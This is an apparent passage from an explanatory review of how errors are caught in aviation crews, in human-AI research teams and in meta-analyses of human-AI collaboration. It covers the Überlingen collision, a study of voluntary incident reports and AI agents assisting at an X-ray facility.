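| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS issues "climb" as the pilot pushes the nose down | TCAS issues "descend", and the pilot begins to do so about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the crew acknowledge it | |
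| 21:35:10 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew tell the controller that they are in a TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Three seconds after the TCAS command to climb, the Tupolev's copilot pointed out that it contradicted the controller's instruction to descend. The instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "descend?" The pilot flying then pulled back on the control column, and the rate of descent stopped increasing. At that moment the controller repeated his instruction, which interrupted the discussion, and the pilot pushed the nose down again. When TCAS issued a command to climb faster, the copilot repeated, "It says 'climb'!"

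The copilot was sitting behind the pilots and had no official function on this flight. His objection was correct, but the others did not have to resolve it before continuing the descent. The controller's second message may also have seemed to confirm the first, although it came from the same source and contained no new evidence for descending. The controller probably repeated the message because the crew had not acknowledged it aloud. He then told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

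When the controller gave these instructions, nobody had told him about the TCAS commands. His first message began before TCAS had issued any. The Boeing crew reported their descent 16 seconds after he began the second message and 13 seconds before the collision. The Boeing's copilot had gone to the lavatory just before the first warning, so the captain was alone at the controls when TCAS issued the command to descend. This may have delayed the report. TCAS could not take a controller's spoken instructions into account.

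### When two correct answers make a wrong one

Duplication had partly worked. The BFU concluded that the controller noticed the conflict too late to guarantee the prescribed separation, but TCAS also detected it. The Tupolev crew had been discussing the approaching aircraft for more than a minute and a half before the first warning.

Either solution would probably have prevented the collision if everyone had followed it. The aircraft collided 1,110 feet below the height at which both had been flying. If either had stayed level while the other descended, they would have crossed about 1,100 feet apart, and if the Tupolev had climbed while the Boeing descended, the gap would have been wider. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

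The formula for duplicated tasks doesn't allow for this outcome because it assumes that someone compares the two answers and the whole team adopts one. At Überlingen, each crew chose for itself without knowing what the other had chosen. Both answers were workable, but the crews' separate choices combined into an error that neither the controller nor TCAS had made.

Four of the five Tupolev crew members had taken TCAS training within the previous two years, but the crew lacked a clear rule for this situation. The BFU found that the regulations and instructions on TCAS from authorities, operators and the manufacturer were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". It also noted that none of the Tupolev crew had practised full flight scenarios in a simulator as part of their teamwork training, while both Boeing pilots had done so regularly.

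On the ground, the Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone through quiet periods at night while the other rested. A second controller at the screens might have noticed the conflict while there was still time to talk about it.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, has since accepted that TCAS commands take priority over a controller's instructions. Code7700, a website for pilots, reports the change in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* and notes that pilots trained in the United States already gave TCAS priority.

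A fixed priority suits this problem because the crew has only seconds to act. It also favours TCAS, which coordinates the manoeuvres of both aircraft, whereas the controller had told only one crew to move. But a crew that always obeys TCAS can't correct it when it is wrong. Crews must also report their manoeuvre promptly, or the controller may keep giving instructions based on an outdated plan.

The accident also complicates the usual warning about automation bias, because the Tupolev crew followed a person and disregarded a machine that was right. General advice to be more sceptical of automation would not have helped them.

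### Pilots and automation pulling in opposite directions

In other accidents, the crew did not know that they and the automation disagreed. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, summarises one such accident, involving an Airbus A300-600 approaching Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. The copilot accidentally engaged the "go-around" mode, in which the automation abandons the landing and climbs away, but the pilots kept trying to land.

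The autopilot raised the nose by adjusting the pitch trim, which sets the aircraft's balance. The pilots worked against it with the elevator, which they move with the control column. They felt that the aircraft was hard to control but could not work out that the autopilot's trim was the cause. At that time, the A300's design did not let them override the autopilot by pushing against it. The nose rose until it pointed almost straight up, and the aircraft stalled and crashed at the approach end of the runway, killing 264 people.

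The pilots and the autopilot were controlling the same aircraft at the same time, and each responded to the effects of the other's inputs. This resembled joint work, but they had no shared goal, because the pilots were trying to land while the autopilot was carrying out a command to climb. The pilots also lacked the common ground that would have exposed the conflict. They saw only the combined result of both sets of inputs, so the conflict looked like a handling problem.

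A rule about whom to obey, like the one that followed Überlingen, could not have helped until the pilots realised there was a conflict. They needed a clear indication that the autopilot was commanding a climb, and a way to stop it that worked under pressure. According to Olson, disengaging the autopilot would have been the right action, but the crew had not identified the problem. These two needs match the requirements that Christoffersen and Woods set for automation, that users can see what it is doing and can redirect it.

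A crash near Strasbourg in January 1992 shows how a misunderstanding can begin with a single entry. In Olson's account, the crew of an Airbus A320 meant to set a descent angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and treated the entry as a command to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, a three-degree path loses only about 740 feet per minute, so the aircraft descended more than four times as fast. It hit the ground several miles short of the runway.

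Someone who checked only the digits would have found nothing wrong, as with the pounds and kilograms in the fuel example. The crew needed to check what the autopilot would do with those digits. Olson cites research showing that pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to look at particular indications to confirm that the system is behaving as they expect. This is efficient when their expectations are right, but it makes unexpected actions easy to miss.

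Olson's summaries are brief and rely on other people's accounts, so they are better evidence for the sequence of events than for how well the crew members worked together.

### Who notices errors on airline flights

Most in-flight errors never lead to a crash. Alexander studied some of these errors using a US database of incident reports that pilots and other aviation workers file voluntarily. She reviewed 1,091 reports about commercial passenger flights from 1988 to 1996 and analysed 245. Many of the others did not involve an operator's error or did not state how the error was detected.

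She sorted the errors into three types. A slip is a correct intention carried out wrongly, as when a captain means to enter 8,000 feet but enters 3,000. A lapse is a failure to do something, as when a distracted captain forgets to level off at 10,000 feet. A mistake is a wrong intention. For example, one captain landed very hard after waiting for the automation to call out 30 and 20 feet before raising the nose, unaware that it skips these calls when the aircraft descends too quickly.

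| Who noticed the error | Slips | Lapses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who made it | 14% | 26% | 19% |
| The other crew member | 26% | 16% | 22% |
| Air traffic control | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| Other ground staff | 0% | 6% | 3% |

Air traffic control noticed more than half of the errors of each type (slips, lapses and mistakes), and the differences between types were not statistically significant. Alexander nevertheless suggests in her abstract that pilots catch their own slips, while lapses and mistakes usually need a controller's help. She reasons that pilots correct most slips too quickly for them to become incidents. This may be true, and it fits with slips being only a fifth of the errors in her sample, but the reports can't confirm it because they exclude slips that pilots corrected at once.

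The same selection inflates the controllers' share. Pilots who file a report receive some protection from penalties, so they have the most reason to file after a controller has seen them break a rule. A pilot who catches a wrong altitude setting before the aircraft moves has nothing to report.

Controllers do have one advantage, though, because they know both the assigned altitude and the altitude the aircraft is flying. A pilot who mishears the assigned altitude will monitor the wrong one, and closer monitoring will only make everything look more correct. The other pilot may also catch the misunderstanding, having heard the same radio message. In both cases, the person who catches the error knows the original goal independently of the pilot who misheard it.

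### How the crew found errors

Alexander could identify what had alerted the crew in 120 incidents. Routine checks revealed the error in 31% of them. In 23%, the crew was alerted by the unexpected result of an action that did not affect the aircraft's flight, such as a radio channel going silent after a pilot changed the wrong frequency. Suspicion prompted a check in 15%, the aircraft's behaviour revealed the error in 14%, and alarms revealed it in 13%. In the remaining 4%, the equipment blocked the wrong action.

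Routine checks seemed particularly useful for finding lapses. They revealed 17 of 36 lapses (47%), compared with 12 of 37 mistakes (32%) and 5 of 17 slips (29%). This makes sense because a forgotten action produces no result that would attract attention, but in a scheduled check people inspect the setting whether or not anybody suspects a problem. Unexpected results of actions revealed slightly more mistakes than routine checks did.

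This link between error type and means of detection is weaker than it looks, because the differences between the three types were not statistically significant. The breakdown by type also covers only 90 of the 120 incidents and includes only two of the 16 alarms. Alexander does not explain the omission, so it is hard to tell which errors alarms caught best.

The difference between familiar and unfamiliar problems was statistically stronger. People noticed their own errors in 12 of 24 cases when crews were working out a new problem, but in only 3 of 29 when crews were applying a familiar rule. Alexander suggests that people solving a new problem are less sure of themselves and look for evidence that their solution has worked, while people who apply a well-learned rule in the wrong situation feel no such doubt. If she is right, a second checker helps most when the first person is confident,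 so it is risky to get a second opinion only when somebody asks for one.

### What the second pilot contributes

The crew member who had not made the error noticed 42 (about 19%) of the 224 errors that Alexander totals by source. Having only one pilot at the controls would remove that check. But the reports can't show how many of the 42 a controller or an alarm would have caught soon afterwards, or how many other errors the second pilot corrected before they became incidents.

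Alexander found that the other crew member noticed the error more often on highly automated aircraft (26 of 121 reports, or 21%) than on conventional ones (7 of 124, or 6%). She had expected the second pilot to be less useful on automated aircraft, because one pilot can enter data without the other easily seeing it. The actual gap may be smaller, because she appears to have grouped 34 reports about the MD-80 with the automated aircraft in some other comparisons. If she did so here, the shares would be about 17% and 8%.

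An earlier analysis of altitude errors by Degani and colleagues, which Alexander cites, found a similar pattern. Crews noticed roughly 100 of 186 such errors on automated aircraft and 70 of 185 on conventional ones. Clearer displays of the target altitude could explain the difference, or second pilots on automated aircraft may notice errors later, after they have become serious enough to report.

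These findings may be consistent with Skitka's simulator experiment, in which adding a second student brought no significant benefit. She counted every planted failure, including those nobody noticed, whereas incident reports contain only errors that someone eventually found. A second pilot could catch many of the reported errors and still miss a large share of all the errors that occur.

Working with others can also cause errors. In Alexander's sample, 20 lapses but no slips followed an interruption, for example by a flight attendant or a passenger in the cockpit's spare seat. A procedure that adds cross-checks may therefore create new lapses if it interrupts people during a task.

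### A scientist and five agents at an X-ray source

With complete logs, researchers can trace errors that never became incidents. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, kept every message from three sessions at the National Synchrotron Light Source II, an X-ray facility in New York State. One scientist and a team of AI agents spent more than 50 hours across the sessions mapping how tiny particles arrange themselves in thin films.

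A lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks for four specialist agents. One operated the instrument, one analysed the data, one chose where to measure next and one produced live reports and maps. This was mostly split work, and nobody repeated the whole job independently, but the scientist could follow the results, question any agent and change the goal during the experiment, which added elements of joint work.

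Afterwards, an AI system read the transcripts and identified 392 corrections. For each one, it tried to determine who introduced the error, who caught it and who fixed it.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Two or more participants involved | 61% | 68% | 59% |
| One participant made, caught and fixed the error | 13% | 7% | 9% |
| Lead agent's errors caught by the scientist | 12 of 53 (23%) | 4 of 73 (5%) | 11 of 64 (17%) |
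| Specialist agents' errors caught by the scientist | 3 of 24 (12%) | 8 of 64 (12%) | 15 of 57 (26%) |
| Scientist's errors caught by an agent | 4 of 5 | 8 of 9 | 7 of 7 |

The second and third rows don't add up to 100% because the records of some corrections identify only one participant and don't cover every step. The second row also doesn't measure how often a partner caught someone else's error, because a correction counted as having two participants even if an agent noticed its own error and asked another to fix it. Many corrections took place entirely between agents.

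Across the three sessions, the scientist caught 53 of the 335 errors attributed to agents in the log, or about 16%. The lead agent caught 46% of its own recorded errors, and the specialists caught 27% of theirs. Some of this self-correction may have depended on the team, because another participant's question or result can prompt an agent to recheck its work.

### Different partners, different evidence

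The scientist often found errors by judging whether the maps made physical sense. In one case, the scientist saw that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong kind of particle arrangement, and the agents then found a bias in how the program chose positions. The scientist also noticed that the program was reporting particle directions where the data contained no valid signal.

In the clearest example, the team had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting by checking the instruction. But the scientist saw on the live map that the measured points still lay on a grid 0.05 mm apart. The agent responsible for choosing positions then found the fault in the program and corrected it.

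The agents were good at catching the scientist's factual errors. The lead agent noticed that the scientist had named the wrong data folder and that a measurement value was off by a factor of ten. When the scientist said the team had not collected any data yet, the lead agent found the files. The analysis agent used calibration data to show that the scientist's figure for the sample-to-detector distance was inaccurate.

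Luthra and colleagues see the agents and the scientist as complementary, because the agents could search code and files quickly while the scientist could judge whether a result was plausible. The evidence is mainly a set of examples, but it fits the earlier arithmetic, in which partners gain more from each other when they struggle with different errors. The scientist's objections also led to repairs, unlike the ignored request in the simulated copper-dating team. The scientist reported making only one fix personally, so noticing a problem did not require the skill or time to rewrite the program.

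Who caught the errors also depended on how well the agents were working. In the second session, the lead agent could process much less text at once, and the system had to condense its record of the conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. The specialists caught 43 of the lead agent's 73 errors, often by correcting what it said about their programs. Their separate memories seem to have helped the team catch errors when the lead agent lost track.

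This protection required a lot of communication. The teams exchanged 1,362 to 1,881 messages per session, and about half were mainly status updates. The scientist wrote 16–19% of the messages but less than 1% of the text. Starting the first automated measurements took 100 to 133 minutes. Luthra and colleagues say a basic set-up used to take about six hours, and an automated experiment typically needed three experts. Their comparison does not include the earlier work of preparing the agents' instructions, and they did not run the same experiment with a conventional team.

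### What three sessions can establish

The shares in the log count only errors that somebody caught, so they are not error-detection rates. This applies to the 12% of the specialists' errors that the scientist caught. If the agents had overlooked more of their own errors, the scientist's share could have risen while the results became worse. Errors that everyone missed would not appear in the log, and these matter most for judging whether the team was safe to rely on.

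The increase from 12% to 26% in the third session is also hard to interpret, because it could be chance or the scientist may have become better at supervising the agents. The work had also changed, since the third session produced maps of particle direction in which a person could spot implausible results. With one scientist, one facility and one agent platform, the logs aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. All the agents also ran mainly on the same model, so they may have missed the same errors, and the scientist may have missed them too.

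The analysis of the logs adds some uncertainty because an AI model from the same company as the agents' model identified the corrections and decided whom to credit. Two models from another company agreed with every step in 84% and 79% of the corrections, and a human reviewer agreed with 18 of a sample of 21. Luthra and colleagues still found that most corrections involved several participants when they counted only those that both outside models had confirmed. To find out how many errors escaped the whole team, researchers would have to plant known errors in the data or programs, as experimenters did in the flight simulators.

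## Meta-analyses of human-AI performance

Three sessions with one scientist can't show whether people and AI generally do better together, and most of the experiments so far cover only one kind of task. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Researchers can put different measures on one scale with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. A g of 0.5 means that one group's average was half a standard deviation higher.

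### Better than people alone, worse than the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments with reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations achieved augmentation, performing better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but not synergy, because they performed worse than the better of the two alone (effect size −0.23).

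Human-AI combinations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = -0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all the AI's answers.

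The formula for duplicated tasks roughly estimates how well people settled disagreements, although they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. If the errors were unrelated, then when only the person or the AI was right, people chose the correct answer about 86% of the time on the bird task but only about 60% on the review task. Always believing the AI would have correctly settled 69% of those disagreements about reviews.

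Performance also varied by the kind of task. Combinations scored 0.27 below the better partner when people chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 above when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Checking for errors usually means choosing between "error" and "no error", so the average for fixed-choice tasks is probably more relevant to error detection.

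### Learning when to trust the AI

People may settle disagreements badly in experiments because they never find out who was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. A typical study was one session of about 30 trials, without practice or feedback.

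Human-AI combinations outperformed the better partner by 0.12 on average with feedback and underperformed it by 0.17 without feedback, though neither average was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 ahead with feedback and 0.31 behind without it). Explanations may help mainly when people can find out whether they tend to be right.

None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Many workplaces also can't provide quick feedback. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's flag may not learn for years that the patient had cancer. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder.

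### An automated update on generative AI

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI, extracts their results and updates the averages on a schedule. The table compares its October 2026 results with those of the 2024 analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
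|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 370 | 1,955 |
| Compared with the better partner | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 370 | 171 |

The update includes experiments that never tested the AI alone. Its comparison of human-AI teams with the better partner working alone therefore uses less than 9% of the effect sizes. These come from 54 experiments, which may differ from the rest in other ways.

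The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is not good evidence that people and AI have become worse at working together. The margins of error overlap, and leaving out eight unusual experiments brings the newer figure to −0.20. The figure can also fall when the AI improves. If people still overrule the AI when it is right, the team can perform better than before but fall further behind the AI alone.

The estimate of 0.53 may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although a standard correction for missing studies left the estimate unchanged. Results also varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, so neither average reliably predicts how a particular team will perform.

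### The finding on division of labour

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which researchers assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. The combinations outperformed the better partner by 0.22, but the margin of error ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the result could reflect a large gain or a substantial loss. In nearly all the other decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

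The update has a clearer result, with more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031) in experiments that had some division of labour. This is the pooled finding most relevant to team structure. It seems to favour splitting tasks, but it is hard to tell exactly what the experiments had in common.

Vaccaro and colleagues preregistered their coding scheme, but in the paper they explain the category only with an example, in which the human and the AI "handled different sub-tasks". They don't name the comparison group either. It presumably consists of experiments in which both partners worked on the whole task. These could include experiments where a person receives a recommendation, which is closer to duplicated tasks, and experiments where a person develops an answer with a chatbot, which is closer to joint work.

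The experiments with divided labour may be just as mixed. In EASA's example of collaboration, the pilot and the system descend the aircraft together. A coder could reasonably count this as divided labour, although it has much in common with joint work. The finding therefore can't be read as a comparison between divided labour and joint work.

The size of the benefit is also unclear, because the text reports p-values but not how large the difference was. A p-value of 0.031 implies a lot of uncertainty. If the test compared two groups, the 95% confidence interval would run from about a tenth of the estimated difference to nearly twice it. "More synergy" could mean a smaller loss, since average synergy across all the experiments was negative.

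### Other explanations for the difference

Researchers did not randomly assign the same task to teams with and without a division of labour, so they probably divided tasks that were easy to divide. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, splitting questions into subtasks helped with factual research but hurt performance on graduate-level science questions, where the parts depended on each other. If most researchers avoid splitting tasks like the science questions, a meta-analysis will overstate how well splitting would work for an organisation that applied it to every task.

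Luck is another possible explanation, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics without adjusting for the number of tests. The 2024 analysis listed 11 characteristics. If the update tested as many, none of them mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.031 or lower would still be about 29%. The chance of at least one p-value of 0.005 or lower would be about 5%, so the augmentation result is considerably stronger than the synergy result. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and want controlled experiments to test the findings.

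Even a reliable benefit from dividing the labour would not show that it helps teams catch errors, because the pooled results include measures of speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. A team that split a job and finished sooner could score higher even if it missed more mistakes. Skitka's students, for example, did better overall with the monitoring aid but missed far more of the events that it failed to report.

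Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) think it may be worth keeping a person involved where rare errors have very serious consequences, as in radiology, even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided that the person prevents some of those errors. They suggest measures that weight each kind of error by how serious it is. A score for the finished work also leaves out the time and effort spent on coordination, unless the researchers measured that too.

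### Can AI agents code the experiments correctly?

The update also depends on AI agents' judgement of how each team worked. One OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, screened 15,495 titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another, GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full papers, selected 420 and extracted their results and characteristics. Vaccaro and her co-authors checked 30 papers at each step (screening, full-text review and extraction). They call this a sanity check and do not report how often they agreed with the agents.

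A model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, also rechecked 30 papers at each step. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. At the extraction step, it found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but with a sample of only 30, nearly 10% of all the papers could still contain such errors. This check also doesn't show how accurately the agent coded the division of labour, which requires more interpretation than copying an average from a table.

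Even trained coders find it hard to tell from a paper how a team worked. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 86 papers on human-AI teaming and related work. Its coders had to decide, for example, whether a paper was about one person with an AI, a group of colleagues or a workplace process. When two coders judged the same paper, they agreed in only 16 of 31 comparisons before the lead researchers settled the differences.

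Shi and colleagues then gave two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, the titles, any available abstracts and, in some runs, search notes. All four runs agreed on the arrangement in 59 papers, but 20 of those answers (34%) differed from the final coding of the full text. The agents in the update read whole papers, so they should do better. Still, agreement between two companies' models should not be taken as proof that both are right, because their errors can be correlated. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their own checks.

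### What studies of human-AI teams have tested

A meta-analysis can compare only the arrangements that researchers have tried. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experimental studies from 53 papers on human-AI teaming by how the members depended on each other. They used four categories from research on human teams:

| Type of dependence | How the members work | Studies |
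|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Each contributes without interacting with the others | 0 |
| Sequential | One must act before another can | 22 |
| Reciprocal | Two members go back and forth | 14 |
| Intensive | All the members interact as a unit | 18 |

The most common team by far was one person with one AI. The largest group of studies (18) examined what Hughes and Habli call AI assistants. In most of these, the AI recommended an answer and the person made the final decision. Either partner could technically have done the whole job, so these studies resemble duplicated tasks in which the person sees the AI's answer.

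Hughes and Habli nevertheless classify the two roles as different, because only the person may decide. In 2024, Vaccaro and her co-authors described a very similar set-up as one in which both partners make a complete decision. An AI agent coding studies for "division of labour" could defend either reading. Because this set-up is so common, the choice could change the result.

The zero in the table means that no study in the typology had members work separately and pool their results without interacting. But in some studies, members answered independently before interacting. In one, three or four people and an AI each answered a quiz question alone, then showed their answers and tried to agree. This is duplication followed by reconciliation, though Hughes and Habli count it as intensive because the members discussed their answers. In another, people estimated a house's price before seeing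 the AI's estimate, then adjusted their own.

The absence of pooled work is also partly due to the search, which covered only papers with "human-AI team" or a similar phrase in the title or keywords. Researchers who have the human and the AI work separately have little reason to call them a team, and the breast-screening trials that tested independent reading fall outside the search. One author did all the coding, so the exact counts may be less reliable than the general pattern.

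The teams' goals in these studies limit what the studies can show about errors. In 20 of them, the team tried to win a game, such as a football match played with cars. A team can win despite many mistakes that neither partner notices, and the final score doesn't record who caught which error.

### Advice that researchers describe as teamwork

Shi and colleagues found a similar problem in how researchers describe their results. In 27 of the 86 papers, one person worked with one AI, and 14 of those papers used terms such as "teamwork", "team performance" or "coordination" for their outcomes or claims. So did 20 of the 23 papers on groups of people working with AI. One paper in the audit was about endoscopists reviewing videos of lesions with AI support, and another was about physicians and nurses working with an AI agent in a simulated intensive care unit. Only the second involved people coordinating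 with each other.

Shi and colleagues chose the papers to cover a wide range of settings, so their counts don't show how common the practice is in the field. They also identified the terms by keyword, so the counts could include papers that mention teamwork without measuring it.

Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Most of the others reported that an AI was present but not whether its output went to one person or the whole group. A reader can often guess when there is a single user. But when two colleagues and an AI examine the same case, a meta-analyst who can't tell whether both people saw the AI's answer first may count their agreement as two independent checks.
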